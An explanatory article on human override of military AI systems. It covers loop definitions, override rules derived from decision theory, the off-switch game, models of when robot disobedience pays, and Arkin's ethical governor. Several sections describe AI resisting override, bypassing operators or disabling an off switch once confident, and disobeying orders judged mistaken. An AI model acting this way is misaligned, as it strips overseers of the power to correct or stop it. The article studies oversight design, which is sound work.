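# Human override of military AI systems and operator trust as the systems grow more capable

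## What it means to override a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in sensor data, to recommend which of them to strike and, in some weapons, to carry out the strike. People supervise these systems, and their supervision depends on the power to override. Overriding a system means replacing its decision or recommendation with a human one, or going ahead despite its objection. How useful this power is depends on how often the system is right, what the supervisor knows, and whether the supervisor trusts the system at the right times. All of these change as the systems become more accurate.

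In a hypothetical case adapted from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Software on one drone marks a vehicle under some trees as a tank from the formation and prepares to strike it. The operator, watching the same video, thinks the vehicle is a farm tractor and cancels the strike.

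### In, on and out of the loop

Whether the operator could cancel a strike depends on how the brigade has set up the weapon. Writers on military AI describe the arrangement by the person's place in a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. The Cipher Brief gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the system applies force only after a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system selects targets and applies force without authorization, while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorizes, supervises or intervenes. The difference matters in practice when an operator hesitates, because a system with a human on the loop will strike unless the operator intervenes, while one with a human in the loop will wait for authorization.

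The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons differently, by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the earlier version of this policy, which CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described shortly before the 2023 revision. Just Security matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to "in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons to "on the loop", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) equates full autonomy with "out of the loop".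 The Congressional Research Service also notes that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons for international talks.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the use of force to people. Ukraine's Avengers platform, for example, picks out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people then validate the targets and allocate the munitions. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming drones without a person approving each intercept, and The Cipher Brief likens it to the Pentagon's operator-supervised weapons. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack), as an autonomous weapon with no supervisor. It can reportedly select and engage targets where jamming has cut the radio link.

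These labels describe how a machine is used at least as much as the machine itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of settings or orders could move the same drone from one category to another.

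The border between decision support and weapon is also uncertain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. The argument has some merit, because a commander who approves strikes from a list makes the last decision, but the software has already made many earlier ones, including what to leave off the list. The human role in US targeting may also be changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, revised US targeting doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If this shift happens, operators who can now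 override a system by withholding approval will have to interrupt it instead.

### Stopping a strike and insisting on one

In the tank case, the machine proposed a strike and a person stopped it. An override can also cause a strike. For example, the software might classify the vehicle under the trees as a tractor and hold fire, but the operator, who has just heard from a scout that a tank drove in there, orders the strike anyway.

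Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who designed software to hold armed robots to the laws of war, distinguished two kinds of override in an interview with Communications of the ACM. A negative override is "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". A positive override applies when the robot's software reports that it cannot engage and the operator insists that it can. For a positive override, Arkin's design requires two people to sign off on the strike and sends military lawyers a message for later review.

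An argument for one kind of override does not automatically support the other. The usual argument for human control is that a person should be able to prevent a machine from killing wrongly, which supports the negative override. The US definition of an operator-supervised weapon covers only this power, since it refers to terminating engagements. A positive override removes a restraint, so if the operator in the second tank case is wrong, someone dies whom the machine would have spared. An operator's mistake in the first case lets a tank escape, though it may kill people later.

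Stopping a weapon, however, can do more harm than letting it act. An operator who halts an interceptor during a drone attack may let a warhead reach the people the interceptor was protecting. The harm from a wrong override therefore depends on the weapon's task as well as on the direction of the override.

A positive override can also go unnoticed. If decision-support software ranks a building low or leaves it off the target list, and a commander strikes it on other grounds, the commander has overridden the software's output. But no one has used an override control, and the software may not record the disagreement.

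### From warning to resistance

A positive override is possible only if the machine can disagree, and machines can do so to very different degrees. A mild form is a warning, in which the drone's software reports that its confidence in the classification has dropped, and the strike goes ahead unless someone acts. A request for confirmation is stronger because it halts the strike until a person answers. The 2023 US directive requires something close to this when a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The weapon must then end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator.

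An objection goes further, because it is a claim that the order itself is mistaken. A reasoned objection includes reasons the operator can check, for instance that the vehicle has no turret and its engine is cold. The operator still decides, and can repeat the order and expect the machine to carry it out.

In a refusal, the machine does not carry out the order, because the order conflicts with a rule or goal its designers or commanders have given it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) proposes that a refusing robot explain itself and that a human commander be able to lift the restriction by explicitly accepting responsibility for what follows. This kind of refusal delays the strike and requires someone to accept responsibility for it, but it leaves the final decision with people, whereas a refusal that nobody could lift would not.

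Resistance is any action a system takes to prevent or undo a human override. The drone's software might restore a target the operator has just cancelled, or block the command that would shut it down. Such behavior would defeat one of the Pentagon's principles for AI, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. Refusal and resistance can both leave operators without the result they ordered, but resistance goes beyond failing to act because the system works against the operator's control over it.

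An operator at the console cannot easily tell a system's refusal or resistance from a technical failure. A drone might hold fire because its camera has failed, or fly on because jamming blocked the abort signal. On the screen, these failures look the same as refusing to fire or resisting an abort. An investigator would need the drone's internal logs to tell the difference.

### What an override requires

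A button on a console does not by itself give an operator control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at UN weapons talks, argue that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. The United States prefers to speak of human judgment rather than control, but a US delegation made much the same point when it said that an operator who reflexively approves the strikes a weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

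*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for effective oversight: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The amount of causal power or understanding required depends on the context. To meet these conditions in practice, an operator of a military system needs time, a working link, authority and independent information.

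Time is the easiest of these to measure. At its peak, the Avengers platform produces one identification every 50 seconds, day and night. A lone reviewer could only glance at each. With ten people on duty around the clock, each identification would get about eight minutes, which may be enough for a tank in an open field but too little for a van in a town. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts and commanders may come to rubber-stamp recommendations they cannot re-evaluate. An operator cannot review individual shots from an interceptor that fires within fractions of a second, but can set the rules beforehand or switch the whole system off.

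An override needs a working communications link to reach the machine. Enemy jamming can cut that link, and some weapons leave human control by design. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, gave up control at the final dive, after which a negative override was impossible. Designers must therefore decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets for themselves after a loss of communications. They could still engage a target that an operator had already chosen, so even this cautious rule did not guarantee that someone could call off a strike.

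Authority includes formal permission, but a person needs more than permission to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists permission alongside skill, coordination with other overseers, and willingness, which depends on the person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. An officer who is allowed to cancel any strike but expects a reprimand for every target that escapes may be unwilling to cancel one.

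Independent information is evidence that did not come from the system under judgment. The scout's radio report is independent of the drone's software, unlike the colored box that the software draws around the vehicle and the confidence score beside it. An operator with only the box and the score can see when the software's confidence is low, but has little basis for deciding that it is wrong when its confidence is high. The raw video is partly independent. The operator can look past the box at the picture, but may make the same mistake as the software because both rely on the same camera. The US directive requires interfaces to give operators transparent feedback on the status of the system. This helps them notice a fault in the weapon, but gives them no new information about the vehicle under the trees.

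Lacking a real choice also affects how overseers see their own part. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not settle who was responsible, but they do suggest that people can sense when their oversight role is nominal.

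### Trust, reliance and capability

An operator with time, a communications link, authority and information still has to decide whether to accept the system's output. Capability, trust and reliance are separate parts of this decision. Capability is how often, and under which conditions, the system performs its task correctly. Trust is the operator's belief that it will do so in the current situation. Reliance is whether the operator follows, checks or overrides the output.

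Trust and reliance often occur together, but not always. An operator who doubts the drone's software may follow it because there are four seconds left to decide. Another may trust it fully but still check every target because standing orders require it. Answers to a questionnaire about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people will do at the console, and how often they follow a system is weak evidence of what they believe. Research subjects also have trouble separating trust from related concepts. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of skin lesions, and found that participants could hardly distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy.

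Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual capability under the conditions of use, so matching trust to average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the drone's software is right about 95 percent of vehicles in open country and 60 percent of those under trees, and that six vehicles in seven are in the open. Its overall accuracy is then 90 percent. An operator who expects it to be right 90 percent of the time everywhere is slightly too skeptical in the open and badly overconfident under the trees, where an override would be most useful.

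Trust can also take the place of overrides. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which includes an operator's ability to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how much people can trust the system's performance. Testing before deployment gives commanders indirect control. The better a system does in tests, the more tempting it is to rely on indirect control instead of direct control, and the more it matters whether the tests resembled the battlefield.

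### Four outcomes

The machine is either right or wrong, and the operator either follows it or overrides it. The table below shows the four possible outcomes and the consequence of each direction of disagreement.

| | Operator follows the machine | Operator overrides the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Correct reliance. The drone hits a real tank, or spares a tractor. | Wrong override. A negative override lets a tank escape; a positive override destroys a tractor. Algorithm aversion belongs here. |
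| **Machine is wrong** | Wrong reliance. The drone hits a tractor, or lets a tank escape. Automation bias belongs here. | Correct override. A negative override saves a tractor; a positive override destroys a tank that the software had missed. |

Automation bias means following a system when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Ventura and colleagues call these commission errors and omission errors. Omission errors are harder to catch because the system has given the operator nothing to disagree with. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's correct advice because it comes from a machine. It accounts for only some wrong overrides. An operator can also wrongly override a system without any prejudice against software, for example by insisting on a strike because a scout mistook a tractor for a tank.

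The table also shows why a count of overrides is a poor measure of supervision. Two operators might each review 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and each override 10. The first overrides the 10 wrong ones, so every final decision is correct. The second overrides 10 good ones and accepts all 10 bad ones, which makes 20 wrong decisions, twice as many as the machine would have made alone. Both have an override rate of 10 percent. To tell them apart, someone has to find out afterwards what each target really was, and after a cancelled strike there may be no wreckage to inspect.

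## Models of when an override does more good than harm

Operators deciding whether to override a system can rely only on probabilities and on how bad each outcome would be. Decision theory combines the two in a short rule, which explains why an operator whose overrides improve a mediocre system's results can make a good system's results worse, and when that operator still helps.

### The override rule

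Suppose the drone's software recommends a strike on the vehicle under the trees. Call the probability that the software is wrong p. This is the operator's estimate after weighing everything available, including the recommendation itself. Call the cost of a wrongful strike W (a dead farmer and a burnt tractor) and the cost of a missed engagement M (a tank that escapes). Letting the strike go ahead has an expected cost of p × W, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. Stopping is the better choice when

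p / (1 − p) > M / W

The operator should stop the strike when the odds that the machine is wrong exceed the harm of a missed engagement divided by the harm of a wrongful strike. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent. An operator who is 85 percent sure that the vehicle is a tank should still cancel, because the remaining 15 percent chance of error is above that threshold.

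Signal detection theory, a standard account of how observers tell a real signal from noise, leads to the same rule. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give its formula for the best decision threshold:

β* = ((1 − P) / P) × ((V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN))

Here P is the probability of a real target before the observer looks. The V terms are the values of holding fire correctly (V_TN), striking wrongly (V_FP), striking correctly (V_TP) and missing a target (V_FN). The observer should strike only if the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a target as from something else. Rearranging this condition gives the override rule, where W = V_TN − V_FP is how much worse a wrong strike is than correctly holding fire, and M = V_TP − V_FN is how much worse a miss is than a correct strike. M is small if another drone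 can find the same tank an hour later, and large if the tank is about to fire on a column of trucks.

For a positive override the ratio is inverted, because an error by the operator now kills the farmer. Insisting on the strike does more good than harm only when p / (1 − p) exceeds W / M. With the same ten-to-one ratio, the operator needs to be about 91 percent sure that the machine is wrong before forcing a strike, compared with about 9 percent before stopping one. This difference is a good reason for Arkin's two-person rule.

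The cost ratio also depends on the weapon and the opponent. For an interceptor defending a town, a missed engagement may do far more harm than a wasted missile, so the operator should stop an engagement only when it is very probably wrong. Against a nuclear-armed state, a wrong engagement can do more harm than a missed one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that fighting at machine speed, together with automation bias, could raise the risk of unintended escalation. It also notes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. W in such a case is therefore a very large harm multiplied by its small probability.

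### A thousand engagements

The value of p in the rule depends on the machine's accuracy and on how well the operator can tell its errors from its correct decisions. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 strikes. The operator doubts 80 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the correct ones, and cancels every strike in doubt. If the machine is 90 percent accurate, the operator cancels 80 of the 100 wrong strikes and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Of these 170 overrides, 47 percent are right. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate machines.

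| Machine accuracy | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Share correct | Overriding pays if a wrongful strike costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 1.1 missed engagements |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 2.4 missed engagements |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 12.4 missed engagements |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% | 125 missed engagements |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. As the machine improves, it makes fewer errors for the operator to catch, while the number of correct decisions the operator might doubt hardly changes. The operator is eight times as likely to doubt the machine when it is wrong as when it is right (80 percent against 10), so a doubt multiplies the odds of an error by eight. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, which is close to even, and odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99.

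Suppose a missed target does one unit of harm and a wrongful strike does five. Over 1,000 engagements, the 90 percent accurate machine does 500 units of harm without a supervisor and 190 with one, from 20 wrongful strikes and 90 missed targets. The same supervisor raises the harm done by the 99 percent accurate machine from 50 units to 109.

Overrides can still be useful as machines improve. With the 90 percent machine, 20 of the 830 strikes the operator lets through are still wrong. If a wrongful strike is more than about 40 times as harmful as a missed engagement, even those 830 strikes do more harm than good, and the brigade should not use the weapon at all. Overrides therefore help only when a wrongful strike is between about 1.1 and 40 times as harmful as a missed engagement. For the 99 percent machine, the range is about 12 to 445. Greater accuracy moves the range towards cases where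 a mistake would be very grave, such as a strike near a hospital or on friendly troops.

### What drives the result

The most important figure is the operator's eightfold greater likelihood of doubting a wrong recommendation than a right one, which depends on having independent information. An operator who sees only the software's box and confidence score, and whose doubts are unrelated to the score, will doubt right and wrong recommendations equally often. If the operator doubts 10 percent of each and the machine is right 99 percent of the time, one in a hundred overrides will be right, no better than cancelling strikes at random.

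A subtler problem arises when the operator's information is only partly independent of the machine's. The errors left in a very accurate machine may be hard cases that also fool people, such as a tractor under a tarpaulin that looks like a tank. If the operator catches only 20 percent of these, two overrides in 101 are right, and overriding does more good than harm only above a cost ratio of about 50. Machines can also make errors that no person would make, such as misidentifying a target because of a pattern of shadows. An operator who caught all of those and wrongly doubted only 1 percent of correct strikes would be right in half of all overrides, even at 99 percent machine accuracy. A commander cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone which situation applies.

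The table's accuracy figures also refer to strike recommendations made where the machine is working, and accuracy there can differ greatly from a test score. If the drone's strike recommendations matched the accuracy in the earlier example, 95 percent in the open and 60 percent under trees, the same operator's doubts would be correct about 30 percent of the time in the open and about 84 percent of the time under trees.

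When targets are scarce, a smaller share of an aid's flags are correct. In an experiment by Douer and Meyer, the more accurate of two aids flagged 87 percent of defective items and 13 percent of intact ones. With 40 percent of the items defective, 82 percent of its flags were correct. If only 5 percent had been defective, 26 percent of its flags would have been correct.

Finally, the example ignores differences in how strong a doubt is. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time and the cost ratio is five, an override is justified when the operator's evidence is at least 20 times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right. A vague unease doesn't meet that threshold. A scout near the vehicle might report a tractor 95 percent of the time when it is one and 2 percent of the time when it is a tank, and that ratio of 47.5 would justify an override. So one sensible response to a better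 machine is to keep the override but require stronger evidence for using it. If time allows, a second look is often better than either overriding the machine or accepting its judgment, but the simple rule doesn't account for the delay or the operator's effort.

### What an objection is worth

The same reasoning applies when a person gives the order and the machine objects. Suppose that 5 percent of orders to strike are wrong, and that the machine objects to 90 percent of wrong orders and 5 percent of right ones. Out of 1,000 orders, 50 are wrong, and the machine objects to 45 of them on average. It also objects to an average of 47.5 of the 950 right orders, so about 49 percent of its objections are correct.

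An objection from the machine raises the probability that an order is wrong from 5 percent to nearly half. Under the override rule, that is enough to hold fire whenever a wrongful strike is even slightly worse than a missed one, though a commander may reasonably find it irritating that most of the objections are mistaken. The lack of an objection is also useful information, since only about 0.6 percent of the orders the machine lets pass are wrong. If commanders were more careful and only 1 percent of their orders were wrong, about 15 percent of the same machine's objections would be correct.

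These figures treat an objection as a bare signal, like a warning light. A machine that can write will add an argument, and a good argument seems to make the objection more credible. Whether it should depends on how often the machine argues equally well when it is wrong. Suppose the commander finds 80 percent of both the correct and the mistaken objections convincing. That leaves 36 convincing objections that are correct and 38 that are mistaken, so a convincing objection is correct about 49 percent of the time, the same as an objection without an argument.

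A persuasive argument is evidence that a claim is true only to the extent that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. If a system that argued less well convinced the commander with 60 percent of its correct objections and 20 percent of its mistaken ones, a convincing objection would be correct 74 percent of the time. If a later version argued very well whether it was right or wrong, that difference would disappear, and a commander who still gave weight to persuasive arguments would be misled more often than before. Experiments are needed to measure how often people follow wrong advice.

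A machine's reasons are more useful when a person can check them. Suppose the machine objects that the vehicle has no turret, and the commander can look at a picture from another aircraft. If such claims pass the check in 90 percent of correct objections and 20 percent of mistaken ones, an objection is correct about 81 percent of the time when its claim passes and about 11 percent of the time when it fails. The gain comes from the second picture, and the argument is useful because the commander learns from it where to look.

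### The off-switch game

A machine, rather than the operator, could run the same calculation to decide whether to accept an override at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this possibility with a small mathematical game. A robot is considering an action. A person knows the action's value to them, but the robot does not. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

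If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Suppose a drone estimates a 90 percent chance that its target is a tank and a 10 percent chance that it is a tractor. Striking a tank is worth +10, striking a tractor is worth −50, and holding fire is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting for a faultless operator has an expected value of 9, because the operator allows the strike only if the target is a tank.

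With the fallible operator of the earlier example, who stops 80 percent of bad strikes and 10 percent of good ones, waiting is worth 7.1, still better than acting alone. For a drone that is 99 percent sure, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting only 8.8. Bypassing the operator becomes the drone's best choice once it is more than about 97.6 percent sure, which is the same override rule applied to the machine's decision. In the game, bypassing the operator means disabling the off switch, so a machine whose only goal was to serve its operator would still have a reason to resist being switched off once it was accurate enough.

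Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general form for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person reverses the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's good sense. The second is the expected loss if reversals came at random. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the child has poor judgment.

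Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain, but an underconfident robot is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. An overconfident robot is hard to correct. Overconfidence is the more serious problem for weapons, because the drone's 99 percent is its own estimate. If the enemy has changed its camouflage since the software was trained, the true figure might be 70 percent, and the drone would bypass its operator when the operator was most useful. The game also has only one round and no enemy. In a war, the person at the off switch may be an enemy who has captured the control station, and a drone that stays in the air can gather information that its operator lacks.

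The hardest assumption to accept is that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops it. In the paper's main example, an assistant has obtained a program to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, while the assistant knows only which system the program suits. On the old system, a matching program is worth +3 and a mismatched one is worth −5 because it crashes the computer. On the new system, the values are +5 and −1. All four combinations of system and program are equally likely.

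If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style programs without asking and asks only about new-style ones. She then knows that any program she is asked about is new-style. This is the best policy, and it bypasses her half the time even though both are perfectly rational and share the same goal.

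Garber and colleagues also proved that the machine can always defer without loss if the person has all of its information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all of the person's. By the second result, an operator whose only evidence is the drone's own video has no independent information, and so nothing to add to a drone that makes the best use of that video. When each side has some information the other lacks, giving the person more can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the full version number raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33 and led the assistant to act alone in cases where it had previously deferred. The paper does not establish how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

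The same paper also models messages sent before the decision, and this version comes closest of these models to describing a machine that objects. If the machine can report everything it has observed, the person can make every decision without loss. When the channel is limited, room for one more message can make the machine defer less. But the model assumes that the person and the machine share one goal, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. It doesn't cover a machine that argues well for a mistaken objective or an operator too hurried to read the message.

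### When disobedience pays

In the off-switch game, a person can only allow or block the robot's action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a series of orders. She knows what she values, and the robot has to infer it from her orders. She usually orders the best action but sometimes a worse one, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The robot can follow each order or do something else. Its obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is the average extra value it produces compared with following every order.

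The best possible robot acts on the average of all the preferences that a person's orders make plausible, weighted by their probability. On average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. If a commander has held fire near schools forty times and then orders a strike beside one, her history suggests that the order is a mistake, and a robot that has learned from that history can avoid it. As the robot's estimate approaches her true preferences, it follows only the orders that are optimal. The robot's eventual advantage over blind obedience is larger when the person makes more errors, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants.

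The result reverses when the robot's model of the person's preferences is incomplete. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot missing some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore advise designers to prefer models with too many features over models with too few, and to err towards obedience for now.

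They also propose a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and records whether its estimate from each order alone would have led it to follow that order. If those estimates would often have led it to disobey, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying.

In war, a robot's model of the situation will constantly lack features that matter. A drone whose model doesn't include local ceasefires would treat an order to hold fire as an error. The mathematical model of overrides also treats human mistakes as random, but a commander working from an outdated map makes the same mistake every time, and a robot that learns from those orders would take the mistake for a preference. A trial period of blind obedience is reasonable for a household robot, but letting a military system carry out ten strikes without question is a lot to risk for a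 diagnostic test. When the robot in the mathematical model refuses an order, it does something else, and no commander can overrule the refusal.

### How much the operator contributes

An operator can hold the final say and still have little effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measured that effect for a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to engage with a person:

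Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's choice to engage or abort, Y is the machine's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the machine's output is known. The measure is 0 if the output completely predicts the choice and 1 if the choice does not depend on the output. "Responsibility" here means causal contribution, not legal blame.

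The operator's share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average reading for other objects. Once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the operator's share is less than 20 percent, and at three times it is close to zero. These figures assume a perfectly rational operator, who follows a better machine because that produces the best results. Requiring a person in the loop does not change these shares.

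The operator's share can recover when the operator and the machine have different priorities. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10 percent when both weigh the consequences of errors alike, but rises to between 40 and 50 percent when their decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. A machine designed to give little weight to wrongful strikes gives poor advice to a commander who considers them very serious, however good its sensors are.

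Real people can rely on their own judgment more than the rational operator would. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" items by length, helped by a red or green light from an automatic classifier. Students with a hard version of the task and an accurate classifier should have contributed 12 percent but contributed 46. Together, the students and the classifier had a sensitivity of 2.0, against 2.3 for the classifier alone, so the students would have done better by always following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to students overrating their own ability. The result is a small-scale example of the 99 percent row of the table, although a laboratory game played for points is weak evidence about decisions that risk lives.

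The measure has a more basic weakness as a guide to supervision in war, because it captures how much an operator influences decisions but ignores whether that influence does any good. An operator who tosses a coin for every target gets the maximum score of 1. If a machine marks half of all objects as targets and the operator reverses 1 percent of its decisions, always correctly, the operator scores about 0.08, even if every reversal saves lives. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) avoids this problem by basing blame partly on how much one arrangement raises the probability of a wrong decision compared with another, such as leaving the decision to people alone.

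The calculation for the weapon also assumes that operator and machine observe unrelated properties of the target, that the operator knows exactly how good the machine is, and that time does not matter. Because it ignores time, it gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack (in the loop) and one who can only veto it (on the loop), although hesitation blocks the attack in the first case and lets it proceed in the second. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), which applies the approach to past decisions, adds that an entropy measure does not directly apply when learning or fatigue changes how much people contribute. An operator in the tenth hour of a drone attack is likely to be more practised and more tired than in the first.

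## Machines designed to question or refuse an order

The designers of a machine that can object to orders must decide what triggers an objection, what the operator then sees, and whether the operator can insist on the order. Engineers have mostly written the grounds for refusal as explicit rules. Language models, which armed forces are now exploring, get their tendency to refuse from training, which makes their refusals harder to predict.

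### The ethical governor

Arkin's design, from the late 2000s, places a checking program called the ethical governor between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The governor's rules are either prohibitions, which forbid attacks, or obligations, which require them. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. Obligations, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys inside a marked zone, come from the rules of engagement for the mission.

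When the drone's software proposes an attack, the governor converts sensor readings and map data into simple statements, such as "the target is a group of soldiers" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark", and compares them with its rules. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless there is an obligation to carry it out. Arkin and colleagues chose this strict test, which allows an attack only if the mission requires it, partly because it makes responsibility easier to assign.

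An attack that passes both checks must also be proportionate. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the target's importance. In one simulated mission, a drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor ruled out every release point that would damage either building and chose one that could kill the people in the taxi. The designers had invented the scale of acceptable harm for the demonstration. In a real weapon, someone would have to set that scale, and the scale would determine many of the machine's refusals.

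Another simulation re-enacted a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The fighters were inside a zone where the simulated drone was obliged to attack, but they were standing in a cemetery, so a prohibition on attacking cultural property also applied. The governor blocked the attack and the drone continued its patrol.

### What the operator sees and signs

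Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training into a second program, the responsibility advisor, and picks a mission from a list that a superior has approved. The advisor then shows each obligation in plain language, along with news cases that illustrate it, and the operator has to accept the obligations one at a time. It next shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

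If the governor blocks an attack during the mission and the operator wants to go ahead, the design calls for a screen listing every prohibition the attack would break, with an explanation of each and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can ask to see the underlying law and must check off each prohibition separately. The override then requires the two authorizations already described, ideally from the operator and an immediate superior, each with a separate code. The system logs the override and reports it to US military lawyers and international authorities. To stop an attack, the operator needs only one action at the console and doesn't have to read an explanation first.

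People can therefore override the machine either to force a strike or to cancel one, but the design makes forcing a strike slow and cancelling one quick. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the power to force a strike, so that the machine can err only by holding fire.

Arkin and colleagues treat both overrides as the same logical operation, an "exclusive or" that reverses whatever the governor has decided. This is dangerous if a programmer implements it literally. Suppose the operator cancels a strike on a vehicle, which then drives up to a hospital. The governor withdraws permission to fire. If the operator's cancellation is still in force, it reverses that decision too and allows the weapon to fire. A safe version needs separate commands for "do not fire" and "fire anyway", so that neither changes its meaning when the governor changes its decision.

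Arkin's group ran the governor in simulation and built part of the advisor, but the override screens remained a concept. To test the advisor, an experimenter posed as a new user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The test confirmed that the software retrieved the right text, but later experiments would be needed to find out whether operators who read it would follow the laws of war more closely.

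The governor has no independent information about the target, so it also depends on the drone's software to identify the target correctly. If the software has labeled a tractor as a tank, a rule against attacking civilian vehicles will not apply, and the governor will allow the strike.

### Rebel agents

David Aha and Alexandra Coman of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a framework for designing "rebel agents" in *The AI Rebellion* (2017). *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) defines these as AI systems that can oppose the goals or plans people assign to them, or the attitudes and behavior of others. They can do so on ethical grounds, but also for safety or to get the task right.

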